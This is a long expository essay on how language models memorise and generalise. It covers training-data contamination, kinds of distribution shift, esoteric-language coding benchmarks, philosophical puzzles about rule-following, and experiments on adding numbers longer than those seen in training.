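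*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports such tests for 200 books and 14 models. The amount of memorised text varied widely, but the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, and a few in full. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long, nearly verbatim passages from several commercial models and, in some cases, whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

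The weights don't have enough room to store all the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight therefore has room for 0.18 bits per token. If a model that has learned the general patterns still can't predict about 2.9 bits per token, it can store only about 6% of those bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per weight in small transformers, which would reduce the share to between 1% and 2%.

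A model has to predict text it has not memorised from patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues found that, as they increased the amount of training data, their models memorised until they ran out of capacity, then memorised less as they began to generalise. They link this change to the delayed generalisation seen in small networks. Text that appears many times in the training data is an exception, because storing it once reduces the model's loss on every copy.

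Memorisation and generalisation are partly separable inside a network. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences. As they stored the weights less precisely, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the formula-generated ones. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) also reports a partial separation in the weights. It places arithmetic between recitation and reasoning, since a model may have memorised the rules it reasons with.

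*Reason to Rote* (2025), by contrast, found a large overlap. It examined a language model that had learned some wrong answers in a reasoning task but still answered new questions correctly. The parts of the network that handled new questions appeared to be a subset of those that produced the memorised errors. These findings may be compatible, because reciting a random sequence requires no reasoning, whereas a model that has learned a wrong answer may still process the question in the usual way.

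So a model that can recite a novel may still be able to do more than recite. Even if its generalisation gap is small, it may have recalled a particular answer rather than worked it out, since the question could have been in its training data.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose a source prints sums, and one line in a billion puts the plus sign after both numbers, as in "27 15 + =". Two models give identical probabilities on all other lines. On the rare lines, model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and model B gives it 0.01, so their losses there are about 0.01 and 4.61. Averaged over all lines, their losses differ by less than five billionths. A test set of ten million lines has a 99% chance of containing no such line, and the models then get the same score. But a user who always writes sums this way would get the correct answer nearly every time from model A and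 almost never from model B.

Reizinger and colleagues make this point in general terms. If the source produces text x with probability p(x) and the model gives it probability q(x), the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)). A text that the source never produces adds nothing to this sum, and a very rare one adds very little unless q(x) is vastly smaller than p(x). Models with equal test loss can therefore differ on such texts, and test loss cannot distinguish them however much data one collects, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

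In their first case, they trained a transformer on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which obey two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. They then gave it beginnings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still made the numbers of a's and b's equal, for instance by adding "bb". It did so 43.7% of the time on average, compared with zero before training. They also trained two models with an additional objective, which encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success rates differed greatly.

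Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning. Earlier theorists had shown that a perfect predictor of an idealised text source can learn a task from enough examples in its prompt. Reizinger and colleagues construct another predictor for the same source whose expected loss is as close to perfect as one likes, but which gives the wrong answer after such a prompt. This is possible because any specific long list of examples is extremely improbable as ordinary text, so an error there adds almost nothing to the expected loss.

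Models that give identical outputs on every input can still behave differently after fine-tuning. For example, suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights in turn. One has weights 1 and 1, and the other has 10 and 0.1, so both leave the input unchanged. In a small training step, each weight changes in proportion to the other, and the product changes in proportion to the sum of their squares. That sum is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the second initially learns about 50 times as fast from the same example. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment with real transformers in which models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

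These arguments prove that low test loss does not guarantee these abilities, but LLMs may still have them. The transformer trained in the ordinary way extended the letter-counting rule fairly often, although its loss did not reward this. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the result to inductive biases, which are tendencies of the network and the training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. They suggest that a bias towards simplicity might help models generalise to new combinations. But this bias would not always favour the right rule. When no training sum requires a carry to pass through a column, the faulty shortcut for carrying is slightly simpler than correct addition.

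## When an input counts as new

A model's test loss is weak evidence of how it handles inputs that its training source rarely or never produces. These are often the inputs people mean when they say a model can or can't cope with something new. But an input can be new in several ways, and some are much harder for a model to handle than others.

### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose a model's training data contains this problem and its answer, 31: "Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils does she have left?"

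If a user writes "Tom" instead of "Ana" and "gives 5 away" instead of "gives away 5", the result is an unseen string, because that exact sequence of characters was not in the training data. Most of what users type is new in this sense. A model can still answer correctly by recalling a stored answer and ignoring small differences in wording.

If Ana instead buys 7 boxes of 16 pencils and gives away 23, the problem is new to the model but of a familiar type. The stored answer is now wrong, because the correct one is 89. But the model could still produce 89 with a template that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third.

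Now suppose the training data has problems about boxes and problems about percentages, but none about both. A question in which Ana buys 7 boxes of 16 pencils and gives away 25% of the pencils is then an unseen combination of familiar parts. The template gives 112 − 25 = 87, but the correct answer is 84.

Finally, an input can come from a region that the training data did not cover. For example, a user might ask for a program that solves the pencil problem in a programming language that appears nowhere in the training data, and include the language's manual in the prompt. The model then has to learn the language as well as solve the problem. Another example is a sum much longer than any in the training data.

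The boundaries between these kinds depend on how one describes the input. Even the problem of a familiar type could count as a new combination, because the numbers 7, 16 and 23 may never have occurred together in a training problem. It is therefore more informative to state how an input differs from the training data, and which simpler methods would fail because of that difference, than to call it new.

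### Contamination

To apply these distinctions, we need to know what the training data contains. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that researchers have found large parts of many common benchmarks in pretraining data. Researchers usually check for such contamination by searching for runs of words or tokens that the test and the training data share, but this can miss rephrased questions. A search for shared runs of ten words would miss the question about Tom, although a model that had memorised the one about Ana could answer it. Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that such rephrased questions can affect test scores.

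Even when a model's training data is public, it can be hard to check whether a test question is new to the model. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested OLMo2, a family of models with open training data, and found that searching so much text for their test questions was harder than they had anticipated. They also tried two methods for detecting memorisation from a model's behaviour, but the results were mostly inconclusive.

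Another approach is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school-level word problems, and called the new set GSM1k. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions. That suggests some contamination, but a model that falls from 80% to 72% evidently did not need stored answers for most of the questions. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turned GSM8k questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and models of the time often did worse when only the numbers changed. Leading models now solve nearly all school-level word problems, so new ones of the same type no longer reveal much about how far the models generalise.

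Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for signs of novelty inside a model. They trained a small transformer only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. Misspelled words were therefore almost certainly new to the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to count the features that were active as the model processed text. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than for clean text.

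Typos also activated extra features in Llama 3.1 8B. When 5% of the words in the questions had a typo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. But the internet is full of typos, so they can't be new to these models in the way they were to the small model above. Extra features may therefore mean that an input is confusing, even if the training data contained similar inputs.

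### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis and colleagues tried to find out which training documents made a model's answers more likely. The most direct way would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for millions of documents would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with a method called influence functions:

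influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the loss on the document, f is the log-probability of the answer, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. ∇L(x, θ) shows how the loss on the document changes with each weight. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying the result by ∇f(θ) converts that movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

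As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They then studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as what the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved calculating expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a linear equation.

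For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. A lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps in less influential documents.

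Many of the influential documents instead showed how to solve the problem. For example, documents giving the slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), in mathematical notation or code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers.

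This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure from many documents rather than stored the answers, but only for unseen problems of a familiar type. A document's influence on one type of mathematical question mostly did not predict its influence on another, so the study offers little evidence that models apply a concept across domains.

The sample also covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for operations as common as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning and chose types of question that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They accept that models may retrieve contaminated answers in other cases.

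### Kinds of shift

When researchers control the training data, they can make the test data differ from it in a known way. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, reviews 449 papers on language processing and classifies their experiments along five dimensions:

- The motivation is practical, cognitive (whether a model generalises as people do), intrinsic (whether it learned the intended task) or a concern for fairness.
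- The type of generalisation is to new combinations of familiar elements, new grammatical structures, new tasks, new languages or new domains, or else it is robustness, which means not relying on accidental patterns in the training data.
- The shift is a change in the inputs, in the correct outputs for given inputs, or in both.
- The source of the shift is a difference between natural texts, an artificial way of splitting them, or text that researchers generated for one or both sides of the comparison.
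- The locus is the pair of stages between which the data changes, such as pretraining and testing.

The kinds of shift differ in which part of the probability p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) changes, where x is an input and y an output. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. This happens if a model trains on word problems about pencils and is then tested on word problems about taxes, since the arithmetic does not change. In label shift, p(y | x) changes but p(x) stays the same. The sentence "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software but can be praise in a review of mascara. In a full shift, both change.

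Under label shift, the input may not contain enough information to determine the correct answer. Researchers can often fix this by adding the missing context, such as "mascara review", to the input. Without that context, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model fails to generalise.

Hupkes and colleagues also found many studies that rely on a shift without verifying it, which they call an assumed shift. Some tests in the BIG-bench collection do this because the training data of the tested models is not public. Many claims that a commercial LLM can or can't solve new problems have the same flaw.

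### Do models only interpolate?

Critics sometimes say that LLMs only interpolate between their training examples. Interpolation has an exact meaning in geometry. If each training example is a point with d coordinates, the convex hull of the examples is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

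Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that, by this definition, models almost never interpolate when their data has many dimensions. To see why, suppose that N training points and one new point are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. For each training point p, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to p. Every point x in the convex hull of the training points lies in at least one of these smaller balls. If x were outside them all, x·x would be greater than p·x for every training point p. But x is a weighted average of the training points, so x·x is the same weighted average of the p·x values and can't be greater than all of them.

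Each smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, so it takes up at most 1/2ᵈ of the large ball's volume. The chance that the new point lies in the hull is therefore at most N/2ᵈ. With a trillion training points and 100 dimensions, this chance is less than one in a billion billion. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The calculation shows how quickly interpolation can become rare as the number of dimensions grows. Real data is not uniform, however, and its hull would contain more new points if the data varied in only a few dimensions.

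So the claim that LLMs only interpolate is probably false in the geometric sense. But this isn't impressive, because a program that copies the answer of the nearest training example can also be right about many points outside the hull. Whether a point lies inside the hull also depends on the choice of coordinates. The answer to the pencil problem depends on only three numbers, which can easily lie inside the hull of the numbers in the training problems, even if a representation of the problem's full text lies outside the hull of the training texts' representations.

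A better version of the claim is that models succeed only on inputs that are similar enough to their training examples. Testing this requires a measure of similarity. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) used two in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They listed about 7 million formulas, each with one variable and at most six operations, such as addition, sine or square root. They trained small transformers to take 1,000 inputs and outputs of a formula and write a formula that matches them. They then measured how much formulas differed in syntax, meaning how their parts fit together, and in behaviour, meaning the shapes of their graphs.

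In their first experiment, Voigt and colleagues changed how often different formulas appeared (the distribution's density) but not which formulas could appear (its support). On the first attempt, a model trained on formulas with varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test formulas chosen in the same way as its training formulas, but only about 10% of those chosen differently. A model trained on formulas with varied syntax and behaviour solved about 19% of each test set.

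The second experiment tested extrapolation beyond the range of the training data. Models trained on the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of the collection, measured by either behaviour or syntax, and were tested on the remaining 20%. When distance was measured by behaviour, the models solved 13.1% of both inner and outer formulas. When it was measured by syntax, they solved 18.8% of inner formulas but only 13.0% of outer ones. The models were thus better at producing unfamiliar behaviour from familiar structures than at producing unfamiliar structures. Larger models did better overall, but the gap for syntax remained.

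Voigt and colleagues also found that, when the test formulas came from a different distribution, the ones the models solved were closer on average to the training examples than the ones they failed to solve. They call this sort of generalisation "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", which seems too strong. Even among the outer formulas, the models picked a correct answer from millions of possible formulas on the first attempt 13% of the time. Formulas with unusual syntax may also be harder in themselves, for example because they are longer, and comparing inner formulas with outer ones can't separate difficulty from distance. The models also had at most eight layers and did not write out intermediate steps, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

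### Programming in rare languages

Outsiders can't control what goes into a commercial model's training data, but they can choose inputs that are probably rare in it. EsoLang-Bench, first released in March 2026, does this with esoteric programming languages, which people usually invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and programs in Shakespeare read like plays. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 GitHub repositories labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

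The benchmark tests whether models can solve familiar types of problems in unfamiliar programming languages. Its 80 problems range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. All five languages can in principle express any algorithm, so every problem has a solution in each. A model's program has to pass six tests to count as correct.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in different directions across a grid. GPT-5.4 scored this low even with the language's documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running its program. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels in these languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage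 points on average.

In another version of the *EsoLang-Bench* abstract, Sharma and Chopra wrote that high scores on ordinary programming tests increasingly reflect "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". They think models struggle with the benchmark's languages mainly because training data is scarce, not simply because the languages are hard to use. They point out that models have solved olympiad problems, found new mathematical results, and done well in less common but practical languages such as Rust. They concede that proving their explanation would require a controlled experiment with an invented language.

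The reply is not very convincing. An excellent mathematician can still make mistakes when sorting a list in a language with eight commands and no named variables. Sharma and Chopra themselves say the languages are hard by design.

A follow-up study gives a stronger reason for doubt. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents, which are LLMs connected to tools for editing files and running programs. The agents could run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. The study left out one language, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly. The results for GPT-5.4 were dramatically better:

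| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, best score in Sharma and Chopra | GPT-5.4 as an agent in Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages, while the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11.3%, so tools alone are not enough to score well. In an earlier test reported on the EsoLang-Bench project page, coding agents reached at most 13.8% in any language.

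The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing Brainfuck directly, a technique called metaprogramming. For example, Opus's first program for adding two integers was 1,884 bytes of hand-written Brainfuck, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. A generator can track memory cells with named variables and reuse working code, so there are fewer details to get wrong.

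When Sharma and colleagues banned this technique, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 out of 80 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Whether GPT-5.4 wrote the generator in Python, JavaScript or Rust made little difference. The researchers also tried to teach the technique to weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when it also received a library of helper code, which contained no solutions to the test problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. Difficulty building the tools evidently held Sonnet back more than a lack of advice to use them.

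The strong agents partly avoided the novelty by turning an unfamiliar task into ordinary Python programming, which may be why GPT-5.4 did so much worse when it had to write Brainfuck directly. But the agents still had to apply the rules of Brainfuck correctly, because a Python program that generates Brainfuck only works if it follows those rules. A sensible human programmer would also combine a familiar skill with the unfamiliar rules.

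The agents' results count against scarcity as the main explanation for the low scores in the first study. All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has about 16 times as many repositories. Some repositories do exist for the languages tested, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that these languages are outside the models' training distribution. The two studies show that the same model can solve almost none or almost all of the same problems, depending on how researchers let it work.

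### Does one success predict another?

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that performs well under one kind of shift also performs well under others. They used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on at most 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on new examples from the same dataset and on seven other datasets.

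Scores on different datasets tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues estimated how well a model should do on each of the other datasets, given its accuracy on the one it trained on, and subtracted these estimates from the actual scores. Suppose that, at some point in training, the estimates are 60% for one dataset and 55% for another, but the model scores 65% and 58%. The differences are +5 and +3 points. If the differences for two datasets rise and fall together during training, the datasets have a positive partial correlation.

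The partial correlations between datasets followed no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models.

This is weaker evidence against a general ability to handle shifts than it may appear. The correlations are across stages in the training of one model, not across different models, and the largest model in each family did best on most of the datasets. Accuracy on familiar examples may also partly reflect this general ability, in which case controlling for that accuracy removes some of the ability being measured. The study covers only one task and models with at most 32 billion weights.

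Even so, relying on a single test is risky, because the raw scores show that which of two models generalises better can depend on how the test data differ from the training data. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset designed to defeat superficial cues, where guessing would score 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on PAWS, but on SciTail, which consists of science questions, it scored 60.7% against OPT's 76.8%.

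## Learning a rule or only fitting its examples

Predicting what a model will do in untested cases requires knowing which rule it has learned, if any. But any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so even a perfect test score doesn't show which one the model has learned. Philosophers worked on this problem long before LLMs existed.

### Grue emeralds

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a puzzle about an invented word, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined in 2031 should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

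Whether a hypothesis looks simple depends on the language it is stated in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date by using a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the artificial word, because it would mean grue if someone examines the thing before 2030 and bleen if not.

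Goodman concluded that we favour "green" because it is better entrenched: people have used it in far more past predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) adds that green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us in advance which concepts fit the world. An LLM gets some help from its training text, which has many predictions about green things and very few about grue ones.

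### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave a similar example about arithmetic in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Your past answers fit both addition and quus. For example, 20 and 30 give 50 under either function. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if you meant quus, you should have answered 5.

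Kripke thought the suggestion was absurd, but he wanted to know what makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets you remember every sum you have done and know everything about your own mind, but still asks you to find a fact that makes it true that you meant plus. Goodman asked what to expect of the next emerald, while Kripke asked what makes 125 the right answer by your own standard.

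Both questions apply to the adding model. When no training sum required a carry to pass through a column, the shortcut that gives 900 for 457 + 543 matched addition on every training sum, which made it a kind of quus.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem gives a mathematical version of the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use the example of someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the previous days alone, whether it will be tasty. The three mornings can turn out in eight ways. A method of prediction must give a yes or no for each of seven situations, one on the first morning, two on the second and four on the third, so there are 128 possible methods.

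Each of these methods gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. For example, a method that always predicts "tasty" is always right if all the bowls are tasty and always wrong if none are. Another method predicts "tasty" on the first day and then predicts that each bowl will be like the previous day's. It is also always right if all the bowls are tasty, but it is always wrong if the first is bad, the second tasty and the third bad. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method gets half its predictions right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. The general theorem extends this result to learning methods that label examples they have not seen.

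Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the calculation assumes that learning is impossible. If all eight histories are equally likely, the chance of a third tasty bowl after two tasty ones is exactly one half, so the past contains no information about the future. They therefore reject some people's conclusion that all learning methods are equally good, and conclude only that a method relying on data alone can't do well in every possible situation. To go beyond its examples, a method needs an inductive bias towards some of the rules that fit them.

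If these arguments show that language models follow no rules, they show the same about people, who have also seen only finitely many sums. People's habits don't settle which rule they follow either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her habits determine what she means by "plus", she means an unusual function and has made no mistake. Some numbers are also too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, so nobody's habits distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for those numbers.

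It is fairer to compare which rules people and models pick when several fit the examples. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) makes this comparison for rules built from logical concepts. Across four experiments, LLMs matched human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models, which start with a built-in language for combining such concepts. This suggests that people and LLMs have similar biases on this task, though not that they work in the same way.

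### Kripke's argument applied to models

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to the evaluation of LLMs. They treat a model's training data as its past use of a word or symbol, and argue that no finite test, even one with unfamiliar inputs, establishes that the model has learned the rule for further cases.

One reply appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies that a thing has even when nothing brings them out. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a trained model is disposed to give certain answers to sums it has never received. Barman and colleagues ask how one could know that this is a disposition to add and not to quadd (to compute quus). If a sum fits in the model's input, one can run the model and see what it answers, which is much easier than finding out what a person would do. This can settle any particular case, though not all of them.

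Another objection is that an inductive bias could lead a model to the correct rule. Barman and colleagues ask where the bias would come from. They point out that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but that this doesn't mean they can learn new rules. That is true, but every learner needs some bias, so if relying on one meant that a model hadn't learned a rule, the same would apply to people.

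Kripke answered that a way of extending a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) likewise traces the norms of language to its social function. Barman and colleagues reply that a community keeps correcting a speaker, while a model under test is only compared with a fixed record of past judgments. They add that the practice determines which answer is correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it. The first reply seems weaker, because developers also correct models during training, often with automatic checkers.

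*Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) had earlier taken the sceptical argument further, offering proofs that LLMs cannot learn the full meaning of "every". To understand "every object is blue", a model has to apply the sentence to any number of objects, but its training covers only sequences up to some length. One proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among hypotheses, and that what it learns about short sequences tells it nothing about longer ones. No learner could go beyond its examples under those assumptions, so the proof has the same weakness as the pessimistic reading of the no-free-lunch theorem. Another proof relies on models giving longer texts lower probabilities, but a model can give a long text a low probability and still judge correctly whether it obeys a rule.

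### Sums longer than any in training

If a model has learned to add, Barman and colleagues expect it to cope with numbers longer than those it was trained on, or at least to get worse gradually. They fine-tuned six models, each on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length, and tested them on longer numbers. The models ranged from GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights, to Lucie-7B, with 7 billion.

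They then tried to help the models. For some, they added features to each number that encode its size and its digits. For the smallest, they replaced the usual text output with a decoder that works column by column from the right. For Qwen3-0.6B, they also tried marking which column each digit belongs to. These are some of the results from Barman and colleagues:

| Model and longest training numbers | Method | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
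|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
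| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Marked columns | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Every remedy helped with slightly longer numbers, but accuracy still fell steeply as the numbers grew longer. Marking the columns helped most with the longest numbers, although it gave the model no information about how to carry. Barman and colleagues attribute the improvement to the inductive bias the markings provide.

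The researchers also tried to read the last digit of the sum from Llama 3.2 1B's internal activity. After ordinary fine-tuning, they succeeded only 12.7% of the time, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. With the extra number features, this rose to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer sums. Having the relevant information is evidently not enough, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model has trouble representing long numbers or adding them.

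Barman and colleagues tested two other remedies on a task in which a model judges whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They first told Llama 3.1 70B to assume the answer was yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first number that wasn't positive. This helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. They also trained small transformers to write out the running answer after each number. These transformers could handle longer sequences than those trained only on final answers, but only up to a certain length.

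### Forming a function and applying it

A model might work out the right formula for a problem but be unable to calculate with it. To separate these abilities, Barman and colleagues took 214 school-level word problems and paired each with a new problem of the same structure. In one example, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first had to write the general formula for her income, (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 for one purpose and 53 for another, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17, or $3,485.

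The study tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion weights. None was a leading commercial model. Barman and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which makes them reason at length before answering, and gave none of the models tools.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the new problems directly, with 91.6% and 90.2% correct. But when they had to form a formula and then apply it, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference that was not visible in their scores on ordinary questions.

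Larger numbers widened the gap between forming a formula and applying it. Qwen3-32B formed 191 of the 214 formulas correctly. It applied 181 of them correctly to the original numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. Llama 3.1 70B still formed more than 85% of the formulas, but its score for applying them fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

This drop may have more to do with long calculations than with using a formula. On problems with very large numbers, Qwen3-32B did no better with its own formula (43.5% solved) than with the same labelled quantities and no formula (45.3%). The researchers also told the models which quantities to turn into variables, so the test didn't show whether they could decide that for themselves.

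On simpler addition and subtraction problems, models were often better at giving the numerical answer than the formula. Qwen3-8B got 90.0% of the answers right but only 64.7% of the formulas. But the scoring was stricter for formulas, because an equivalent formula written differently counted as wrong. With five examples in the prompt, some small models did better on formulas. SmolLM2-360M, for example, got 20.0% of the answers right and 45.8% of the formulas.

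Even when a model has an explicit rule, a correct answer is weak evidence that it used the rule. In a set of 500 yes/no geometry problems, each prompt stated a rule, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line. The correct answer was yes for half the problems, so always answering yes would score 50%. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the problems correctly, but only 17.6% with both a correct answer and a sound derivation. Qwen3-32B scored only slightly higher, at 62.0%, but nearly all its correct answers had sound derivations.

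### Paper, pencils and calculators

People who understand addition also make mistakes in long sums, because each extra column is another chance to slip. Someone who gets each column right 99% of the time will get about 95% of five-column sums right, 70% of 35-column sums and 37% of 100-column sums, even though they use the same rule throughout.

Slips of this kind can't explain why the fine-tuned models' accuracy collapsed. If Lucie-7B made them at a constant rate, its 98.6% accuracy on numbers of up to 30 digits would imply roughly 98% on numbers with 32 digits. Its accuracy on numbers with 31 or 32 digits was 13.6%, so what it learned was evidently tied to the lengths it had trained on.

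Qwen3-32B's decline was more gradual. Barman and colleagues gave it a procedure for adding column by column and asked it to write down every step. Its accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit ones. If its chance of error per digit had stayed constant, accuracy would have fallen to about 48%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero, a much larger drop than a constant error rate would produce.

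Yet only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct written steps. When the model added 55,900 and 40,560, its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Over all the sums in this test, its carry was right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. The model must have obtained many of its answers in some other way.

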